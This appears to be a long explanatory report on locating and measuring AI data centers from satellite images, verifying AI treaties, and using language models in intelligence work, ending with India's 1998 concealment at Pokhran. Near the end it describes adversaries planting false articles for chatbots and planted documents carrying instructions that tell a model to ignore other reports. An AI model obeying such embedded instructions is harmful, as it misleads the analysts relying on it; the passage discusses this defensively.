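The search normally starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases as sources of leads. *The New York Times*, for example, alerted the group to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Researchers then looked through images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

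Three features in combination distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, usually on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators:** a row of boxes beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a gray slab with electrical equipment on it. In China it is often inside a building, but the cables coming out are still visible.

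If the images don't reveal the site, the researchers use AI tools to search for documents, such as a building permit with an exact address. Data centers in the United States normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. AI saves Epoch time mainly by finding documents, while people do much of the work with images.

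Epoch gets most of its leads from announcements or reports of projects, and it does not search the whole Earth for unknown sites. It has found some by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers came across others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft. But a secret builder would not announce a project, so Epoch's success with commercial sites is weak evidence of how quickly it would find a hidden one.

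### From fans to chips

After locating a site, Epoch counts the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. Epoch then calculates

IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

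IT power is the power available to the computers and their networks. The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

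A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Errors have been smaller in practice. The model's estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures Epoch had for comparison, and Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the researchers had adjusted the model using some of those same figures, so the close match is weaker evidence than a test on new sites would be.

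Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch treated air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model can't handle Amazon's standard data centers, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch then estimates how many chips the power could run. It multiplies the power rating of one chip by about 1.74, to allow for the rest of the server and the network, and divides the IT power by the result. With chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts, 100 megawatts would run about 48,000 of them. If each chip has the computing power of 2.5 Nvidia H100s, the site has the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s.

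Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a data center. Epoch sometimes learns the type from the company, but usually infers it from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, partly because the number and type of chips are hard to determine. Sales records reduce much of this difficulty, but only for companies whose purchases someone can trace.

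### Coverage and construction times

In March 2025, an earlier Epoch AI database that relied mainly on public reports covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the newer database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the computing power at each site and the world total are both estimates.

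The other half is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also expects to miss many sites under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power.

China's data center capacity is harder to measure. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own data on more than 1,000 Chinese facilities of all kinds and estimates their total capacity at more than 24 gigawatts.

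Data centers take long enough to build that an observer has a good chance of seeing the construction. The sites Epoch tracked in November 2025 took, or were planned to take, from 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of total power. Epoch now says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show land clearing. With a pass every five days and 60 percent cloud, an observer who already suspects a site would wait about ten days on average for the first clear image, a small part of even a one-year project.

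Forecasts of when a site will be finished are less reliable, because they rely on permits and company statements, which describe plans. In November 2025, Epoch expected Colossus 2, a Tennessee data center owned by xAI (now part of SpaceX), to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch's later figures imply that it had about 1.1 million that November.

### Checking what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official statements with satellite images in two case studies. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before was consistent with the announcement, showing the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road. An image from May had already shown two fenced construction yards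 there, before anyone had said publicly that the site would become a data center.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures." Khazna also first expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026.

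At Ajman, outsiders learned what the building was for from the announcement and could use the images to correct the schedule. Someone with only the May image would have seen two construction yards near a housing development and a power station, and would have had no particular reason to think of AI.

The other study covers Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis, where three substations were visible. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one of them. Another was about the same size, so an analyst could guess that it also supplied about 150 megawatts, and the utility's later statements supported that guess. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

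Images also revealed a possible violation. xAI had sought permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane chartered by local opponents in spring 2025 showed 35. The company removed some after public complaints and received approval for 15 permanent ones in July. A satellite image from October showed 12. High-resolution satellite images could also have shown the extra turbines, but the opponents had a reason to look for them.

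The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical images work better for following the construction of data centers than for finding them or monitoring their operations. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are present, but they don't distinguish a data center from most other working buildings. Images taken before the roof goes on can be more useful, because the foundations may show how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

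### Signs of AI at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of whether satellite images can distinguish AI from other computing, because its three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), by two Epoch researchers, compares the cooling equipment on their roofs. One building in the north zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. Buildings in the south and west zones had many more cooling units. AI servers can use over ten times as much power in the same space as average servers and so need more cooling, which led the researchers to judge that the north zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

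Dense cooling shows only that the computers use a lot of power. Huawei's documents helped establish that the campus is for AI, because they describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

The researchers also looked for signs that the computers were on. One image appeared to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. These clues can show that a building is operating, but not how heavily its chips are used.

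Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the dates of construction. For Building 5, in the south zone, they were:

| Date | What images showed | Time since land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing begins | – |
| February 24, 2025 | Outer structure under construction | 16 months |
| June 8, 2025 | Cooling and generators still missing | 20 months |
| May 12, 2026 | Building almost complete | 31 months |
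| August 18, 2026 | Fans moving, building in operation | 34 months |

For at least 20 months, Building 5 lacked the equipment that would identify it as an AI data center. An analyst who waited for that equipment would have had at most 14 months of warning before the building was running. But Building 4 next door had some of its cooling equipment by February 2025, which made Building 5's purpose easier to guess. Huawei was also not keeping the project secret, since clearing began after an official ceremony.

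Cottier and Bye estimate that four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power, but the installed computers may use less. Epoch's database lowers the total to about 216 megawatts by assuming that about 76 percent of the server space is in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district. Only three of the buildings were operating by November. The researchers used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that these three held 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though the researchers had sharp images and knew who owned the buildings.

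That is still precise enough for some purposes. Horinger's estimated computing power is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's, and even the top of the range is only about an eighth, so a government could clearly tell that Horinger was not close to the largest American site.

### Who is using it

Companies often rent computing power from each other, and the terms for a particular site are usually secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as speculative. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, which ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. Epoch acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building can leave the user unknown, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

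A data center's user can also change while the building stays the same. Epoch now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although xAI built it. A new tenant can take over thousands of chips through a contract and a network connection, which satellites can't photograph. An intelligence service would need financial records, intercepted communications, or an inside source to learn who is running what.

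This gap matters most when assessing how close one group is to a decisive lead. An observer could correctly measure every large data center in a country and still not know whether ten companies were sharing them or one company was using them all for a single project.

### How small a data center can software find?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies images of buildings as data centers or something else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test. It missed the only four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

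Four small sites are too few to establish the smallest size the program can detect. If it could find half of all such sites, it would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's ability to detect data centers could fade anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total number of sites or the rate of false alarms, which are needed to judge how useful the program would be in a wide search. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings, checking 1 million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. By comparison, Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts.

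There is also a physical reason to expect trouble tracking small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate what cooling data centers of different sizes need, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of only about 2,000 m² |
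| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | Similar to 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents has more cooling equipment than is usual for a building of its size. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

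Electricity records have the same weakness. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants have similar loads. A data center drawing 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of medium-sized customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is mostly possible down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and gets much harder below that. They acknowledge that this limit rests on Clymer's test alone and that intelligence agencies may do better.

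The limit also depends on the chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's current chips would need about 21 megawatts and be easier to see. Epoch projects that Google's Omaha site will need only 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2028, and at that efficiency a site below 10 megawatts could hold about 23,000. A satellite search that works as well in 2028 as it does today would therefore miss more computing power.

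### Deliberately hidden sites

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 9 percent of Colossus 2's current computing power, but it would have matched the world's largest data center in September 2024.

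Chip sales give a rough upper limit on the number of hidden sites. Of 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to a company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. If one actor had all of those, and each matched one H100 in computing power, they would fill ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. That is an extreme case, since the missing chips probably have many owners.

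*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a data center that was underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with satellite images and public information. For underground sites, Scher and Thiergart suggest the geophysical sensors that governments already use to look for underground construction. Large hidden sites would still need chips, electricity and staff, so suppliers and whistleblowers might expose one that no image showed.

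### Satellite checks for AI treaties

Several researchers have proposed using satellites to check compliance with future treaties that limit AI. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined ten methods for detecting unauthorized training or data centers. Some, such as remote sensing and energy monitoring, need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. Scher and Thiergart think visual and thermal monitoring could be ready within a year. Thermal images could help because a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

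Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the first few treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on each side's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors for verification. But those treaties limited things such as missile launchers, which satellites could count directly. Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. The rooftops at Horinger suggest that they sometimes can, at least for large sites with visible cooling, but verifying a treaty might also require knowing what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes using images to identify suspicious sites and then sending inspectors.

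Governments would have to decide how much uncertainty they could accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about how many inspections to allow. The number each side proposed was a political rather than a technical judgment. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

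Negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar choice about what size of computing cluster to monitor. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100 chips, which would be invisible from orbit. Like Scher and Thiergart, they see chip tracking as the more promising way to enforce a low limit. If governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden data centers only once, when the treaty began.

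## Large language models in intelligence analysis

Epoch AI's researchers find data centers partly by using AI tools to search for building permits, while people do much of the work with images. Intelligence agencies also need to use text as well as images, on a larger scale. At Al Kibar and around Ukraine, satellite images showed that something was there, but analysts needed intercepts, informants and stolen photographs to explain it. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text and can translate, summarize and answer questions. This lets it interpret reports and phone calls, which an object detector can't do. US agencies have used such models since at least 2023, and most of their published results are about speed.

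### What a language model adds to an image detector

Suppose a detector has flagged an unexplained building in a remote valley. An analyst could then use a language model in several steps:

1. The model translates local news, purchase notices and transcripts of intercepted calls.
2. The analyst asks, in plain language, for anything that connects the valley to a foreign supplier. Search software has already turned each passage in the archive into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the question and retrieves the closest passages, even if they use different words.
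3. The model reads those passages and points out names, dates and companies that recur.
4. It proposes explanations for the building and lists the evidence for and against each one.
5. It drafts a report with a reference for each claim.

Michael Hayden's analysts did the fourth step themselves for Al Kibar. A model could repeat the whole sequence whenever a new report arrived.

Linking reports automatically also creates false leads. An archive of 100,000 reports contains about 5 billion possible pairs. If only one unrelated pair in a million looks meaningful, the software will still produce about 5,000 false connections, which someone has to rank and check.

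Language models can also analyze the output of detectors. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. A pattern might be missile launchers leaving several bases in the same week. But NGA gets millions of detections a day. If each record takes up 50 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), a million detections come to 50 million tokens. A model that can take in a million tokens at once would need 50 batches and could miss a pattern spread across them. It would work better if ordinary software first grouped the detections by place and date.

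### The CIA's assistant for public information

The best-documented language model in US intelligence is Osiris, which the CIA built for open-source intelligence. In September 2023, Randy Nixon, director of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, described a tool that would let analysts ask questions about public and commercial data in a chat and see the original sources (ExecutiveGov, 2023). Osiris began operating that year, according to a note in the CIA article *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it, Fortune reported.

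Osiris writes annotated summaries and answers follow-up questions. In an interview SecurityWeek published, the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, called it "an absolute home run" and said it was the only large language model the CIA had disclosed. Its popularity suggests that it saves analysts time but is weak evidence that its summaries are accurate.

Public information such as train videos, railcar records and building permits has helped outsiders detect earlier buildups. An AI assistant that searches such material in many languages could have found the trains heading for Yelnya in 2021 sooner, if someone had asked about them or set up a standing search.

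The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, including some for data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency plans to put AI assistants in its analysts' software and eventually have employees run teams of AI agents. Ellis expected analysts to have the assistants within two years. The assistants would help draft assessments, check findings and identify trends, while people would keep making the important decisions.

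Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggests that a CIA report may have been the first written with no human involvement. That depends on what counts as a report, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was already sending out machine-made products by June 2025. Ellis's announcement of the CIA report shows that a model can produce one by itself, but not whether an analyst would have reached a different conclusion.

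The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, also expects AI to speed up tasks that now take days or weeks, doing them "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). This is a forecast rather than a measured result.

### Language models in Maven

Language models were harder to use on secret material because few had approval to run on classified networks. Washington Technology's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI* (2024) explains that in 2024 analysts could not use commercial tools such as ChatGPT in the secure rooms where they handle the most sensitive intelligence. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to make its models available on classified networks. In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership to offer Anthropic's model Claude on those networks, and Claude later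 powered the language functions of Maven Smart System.

Maven's users can analyze documents they upload, question an assistant in plain language and build small programs without writing code. Pentagon officials said in TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* that during the 2026 war with Iran, Claude turned dense reports into summaries that analysts could review more quickly.

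The most specific claim about speed comes from an unnamed NGA official in Manson's book, who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster. A task that once took an hour would take six minutes with computer vision and 72 seconds with both, so the language model would account for less than five of the roughly 59 minutes saved. The estimate is hard to check without knowing which tasks it covers or how they were timed.

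A fivefold gain would matter more in work that still takes weeks, such as reading the files on an unidentified building. But the gain may not apply to characterization, where analysts may spend most of the time waiting for a source to provide new information.

Maven also has a feature that helps officials share intelligence with allies. It gathers the rules on foreign disclosure, uses a language model to search them, and automatically sends partners the material they are allowed to see. This could shorten the last step of an ally's detection delay. It would probably have helped only a little in late 2021, because the United States held back raw intelligence on Ukraine mainly to protect its sources.

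Government versions of the models can also be less useful than commercial ones. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. This is one person's estimate, but it shows that analysts may not get the full benefit of current models.

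### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed four leading AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes," including intelligence collection, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not limit lawful military uses.

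| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declares the company a supply chain risk |
| Late August | A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down one of two designations and blocks the government-wide ban |
| August 31 | The Pentagon adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offers Google's Gemini |
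| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month period for the handover. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use. According to the Korean news site iNews24, the full transition took longer than planned because Claude was part of many systems.

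The two courts reached opposite conclusions under different laws. The San Francisco judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a restricted model might shut down during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The request for a rehearing was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

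The Pentagon's decision affects intelligence work because NGA, the NSA and the NRO are all part of the Defense Department. The CIA is outside the department, so the August ruling made it easier for the agency to use Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had switched models months earlier. He said its users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was defending the change, so his comparison is not neutral.

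Michael also acknowledged that relying on one company's model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Replacing a model takes time even if the new one is better. Each model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American points out, so analysts must learn to spot a new set of errors.

### Tests on images

Language models that accept images could examine an image and explain it in one step. Tanner (2026), in *AI Can Count Aircraft from Space. Understanding Them Requires a World Model*, describes a test of nine such models on 300 small satellite images. The models had to count the aircraft and sort them into seven types, without any training for the task.

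Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with almost 88 percent accuracy in counting and about 55 percent in sorting. Most of the others scored 74 to 80 percent in counting but only 25 to 33 percent in sorting, where random guessing would score about 14 percent. The models often confused large airliners with small ones, partly because they weren't given the distance on the ground that each pixel covered. A Boeing 737 is about 40 meters long, so it spans roughly 130 pixels at 0.3 meters per pixel. An analyst, or a program that reads the image's technical data, could supply that scale. Tanner's employer, Innodata, sells data for training AI and benefits if models appear to need more of it.

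Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may understate what current models can do. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test published in November, found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people can easily answer. The questions cover general vision tasks, from reading text to visual tracking, and are not specific to satellite images.

Even a low error rate would matter to a defender who checks many sites every day. If a model checked 1,000 sites a day and was right 97 percent of the time, it would make about 30 errors daily. Many would be false alarms that a second look could remove, but the model might also repeat the same mistake about a site until a person or a sharper image corrected it.

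### Tests of geolocation and forecasting

Analysts often need to identify the location shown in a photograph or video. In *Have LLMs Finally Mastered Geolocation?* (2025), Bellingcat gave 20 models the same 25 unpublished travel photographs. Three versions of ChatGPT did better than Google Lens, a widely used reverse image search tool. Some models gave confident but wrong answers. Twenty-five photographs are too few to rank models with similar scores, but the test shows that by mid-2025 a general model could compete with a specialized search tool. Such a model could give an analyst a short list of places to compare with satellite images.

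For forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks models about events that have not happened yet, so that they can't have read the answers. It uses the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09. In October 2025, after an adjustment for difficulty, the best model scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for a group of people with excellent forecasting records. The institute's trend line had models catching up in late 2026.

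A model that matches the best human forecasters on ForecastBench may still struggle with a rare buildup, because many of the benchmark's questions are about prices, economic statistics or conflicts with a long record of data.

### Invented facts and overconfidence

Language models sometimes state things that none of their sources support. Mulchandani advised treating them like a "crazy, drunk friend," who can be insightful but also makes things up. In a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists judged about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and serious problems with sources in 31 percent. The study tested consumer products from mid-2025, and models have improved since.

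Links to original sources make errors easier to catch, but only if someone checks that each source supports its claim. Checking a summary of 40 claims at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, which may use up most of the time the model saved. An analyst can instead check the few claims that would change the conclusion if wrong. For Al Kibar, the analyst would check a report about a reactor part before one about the color of a fence.

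The same idea can help with images. An earlier model that Ramirez and colleagues trained to describe military vehicles in radar images sometimes invented details. They then built a version that first retrieves similar images with known labels. A person can judge from those images whether the comparison is reasonable.

A model can also assign too much confidence to a conclusion that its sources do support. The usual remedy is calibration, adjusting the model's stated confidence to match its record. If only 70 percent of the answers it rates at 90 percent confidence are right, users can treat 90 as 70. Calibration requires many past answers with known outcomes, but an agency may have only a handful of confirmed secret weapons plants.

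Ordinary construction could provide more test cases. An agency could show a model the first year of images from some of the 28,500 sites in the SMART dataset, ask what each site would become, and compare the model's confidence with how often it was right. With 200 answers that the model gave with 90 percent confidence, the agency could estimate the true success rate of such answers to within about four percentage points. But the result would apply mainly to builders who weren't hiding anything, since a plant disguised as a warehouse could fool a model that was well calibrated on real warehouses.

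### Shared errors and planted material

If every analyst uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose three analysts each have a 20 percent chance of overlooking an important clue. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8 percent of the time. If they all rely on one model's summary, and the summary omits the clue 20 percent of the time, all three could miss it 20 percent of the time. Mulchandani described a related "rabbit hole" problem, in which a model focuses too narrowly.

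Using several models gives limited protection against error because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The Pentagon's move to several suppliers will therefore provide only a partial check, and only if different models examine the same evidence, rather than one handling documents and another handling planning.

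A person can check a model's answer more independently by reading the original reports first. The CIA used a separate team in this way in 2007 to challenge the conclusion that Al Kibar was a reactor. This kind of review takes time, so agencies would probably reserve it for their most serious warnings.

An adversary can also publish false material for models to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) used different questions and got a much lower figure, 5 percent. It also found that chatbots mostly cited Pravda sites when few reliable sources covered the subject.

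If the only articles about a remote construction site say it will be a fertilizer plant, a large language model may accept the claim. The model will become far too confident if it treats ten articles that copy one planted press release as independent sources. For example, if each independent article would double the odds that the plant makes fertilizer, the model would multiply the odds by about 1,000, when a single source should only double them.

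Source vetting can remove much of this error. Software can trace articles to their first publication, check who owns a website and give less weight to sites with a record of false claims. An analyst can then look for evidence that is expensive to fake, such as a suitable power line or deliveries of the right raw materials. Vetting works less well on a source with no record, or on a genuine newspaper that an official has misled. Planted documents can also contain instructions for the model, such as to ignore other reports, so agencies need to keep the model from following instructions in its sources.

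### Faster reports and earlier warning

Language models most clearly save time after someone has a reason to look at a site, by helping to translate, find old reports, compare explanations and draft. They can also help earlier by searching public records for unusual purchases or permits and suggesting places to photograph. That could save months if the records exist and nobody has connected them, as may have been true of some of the old reports about North Korea and Syria. A model can't supply a missing intercept or photograph, and it may only slightly shorten the time officials take to accept a warning.

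None of the published results from the CIA, NGA or the Pentagon measures whether warnings come earlier. They describe the number of users, the speed of targeting, the first automated report or officials' expectations. Writing a report in an hour instead of a week may bring a warning forward by up to a week, but only if the writing was delaying the warning.

An agency could test whether a model gives earlier warning by replaying an old case. It would give the model the reports and images in the order they arrived, then compare the date when the model first identified the buildup with the date when analysts did. The test would also have to include many places where nothing happened, to count false alarms. Famous cases such as Al Kibar would make poor tests because current models' training data includes accounts of how they ended. Intelligence agencies are in the best position to run the test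 because they have classified cases that are not in the training data.

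## India's 1998 nuclear tests and concealment from image analysis

At Al Kibar, Syria disguised a building that US analysts had not seen before. India had a harder task in 1998 because the United States already knew that Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, was India's nuclear test site and regularly photographed it by satellite. India still deceived the analysts who studied the images, and it surprised American officials when it exploded three nuclear devices there on May 11 and two more on May 13. Researchers have since tested ways to deceive software as well.

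### The lesson of 1995

In late 1995 US satellites photographed preparations for a test at Pokhran. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed some of the images to Indian officials, and India called off the test. Even with clear pictures, American officials were unsure whether India's prime minister had approved a test, according to documents published by Burr (2013).

Clark (2021) argues in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that disclosing the images taught India which signs US analysts looked for. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the 1998 intelligence failure, was more cautious. He said at a press conference that he thought the disclosure had hurt US intelligence "a little bit" but had probably averted a test (CIA, 1998).

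### Working between satellite passes

Colonel Gopal Kaushik, who commanded the army engineers at Pokhran in 1998, said in an *Economic Times* interview (reposted by the blog harshaldewangan, 2018) that his men worked at night and returned their equipment to its usual places before morning. Water pumped from the shafts would have darkened the sand, so they carried it away through buried pipes. They also played cricket to make the site look relaxed. *SHAKTI 98*, a memoir by an Indian general (Chand, 2020), describes soldiers rebuilding the small dunes that the wind would normally have formed overnight. The scientists wore army uniforms, although some kept their sports shoes because they couldn't get used to the boots.

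May sandstorms helped hide the preparations by blocking cameras and covering tire tracks. The United States also had two radar satellites that could image the ground through the dust, but their orbits were predictable. AP's *CIA searching for answers behind its India-Nuclear failure* (1998) reports that US officials believed the Indians had stopped suspicious work whenever a satellite passed over.

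They had plenty of time between passes. The satellites photographed Pokhran only once every 6 to 24 hours, according to Geospatial World's *Pokharan ’98*. Suppose a crew needs *s* hours in each gap to bring out its equipment and hide it again, and a satellite passes every *R* hours. The share of time left for work is

1 − *s*/*R*.

One job at Pokhran was to put 6,000 sandbags into a shaft. Kaushik measured one minute per bag, and at that rate the job would have taken 100 working hours. The table shows how much time would pass before the crew finished if *s* is two hours and they work in every gap, day and night.

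| Time between passes | Share of time left for work | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 92% | 4.5 days |
| 6 hours | 67% | 6.3 days |
| 4 hours | 50% | 8.3 days |
| 3 hours | 33% | 12.5 days |
| 2 hours | 0% | never |

A radar pass every four hours, which commercial operators can now offer for a chosen site, would have slowed India's preparations but not stopped them. Hiding becomes impossible only when the gap between passes leaves no time for work after setting up and packing away. A crew facing several constellations would also have to track hundreds of satellites and hide from all of them, because it couldn't tell which ones were taking pictures. Kaushik's engineers were already short of time. He said that in 1995 and 1996 the satellites had detected half a day's work, so he found a much faster way to fill the shaft.

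More frequent satellite passes would have helped most in detecting activity that takes only hours. Much of the construction at Pokhran was already finished, because three of the shafts used on May 11 dated from the 1980s. The engineers mainly had to hide vehicles, cables and disturbed sand, which, unlike a half-finished factory, they could remove or cover before dawn. India's success is good evidence that a state can hide the last preparations at an existing site, but weaker evidence that it could hide a large new one.

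### One analyst for the whole problem

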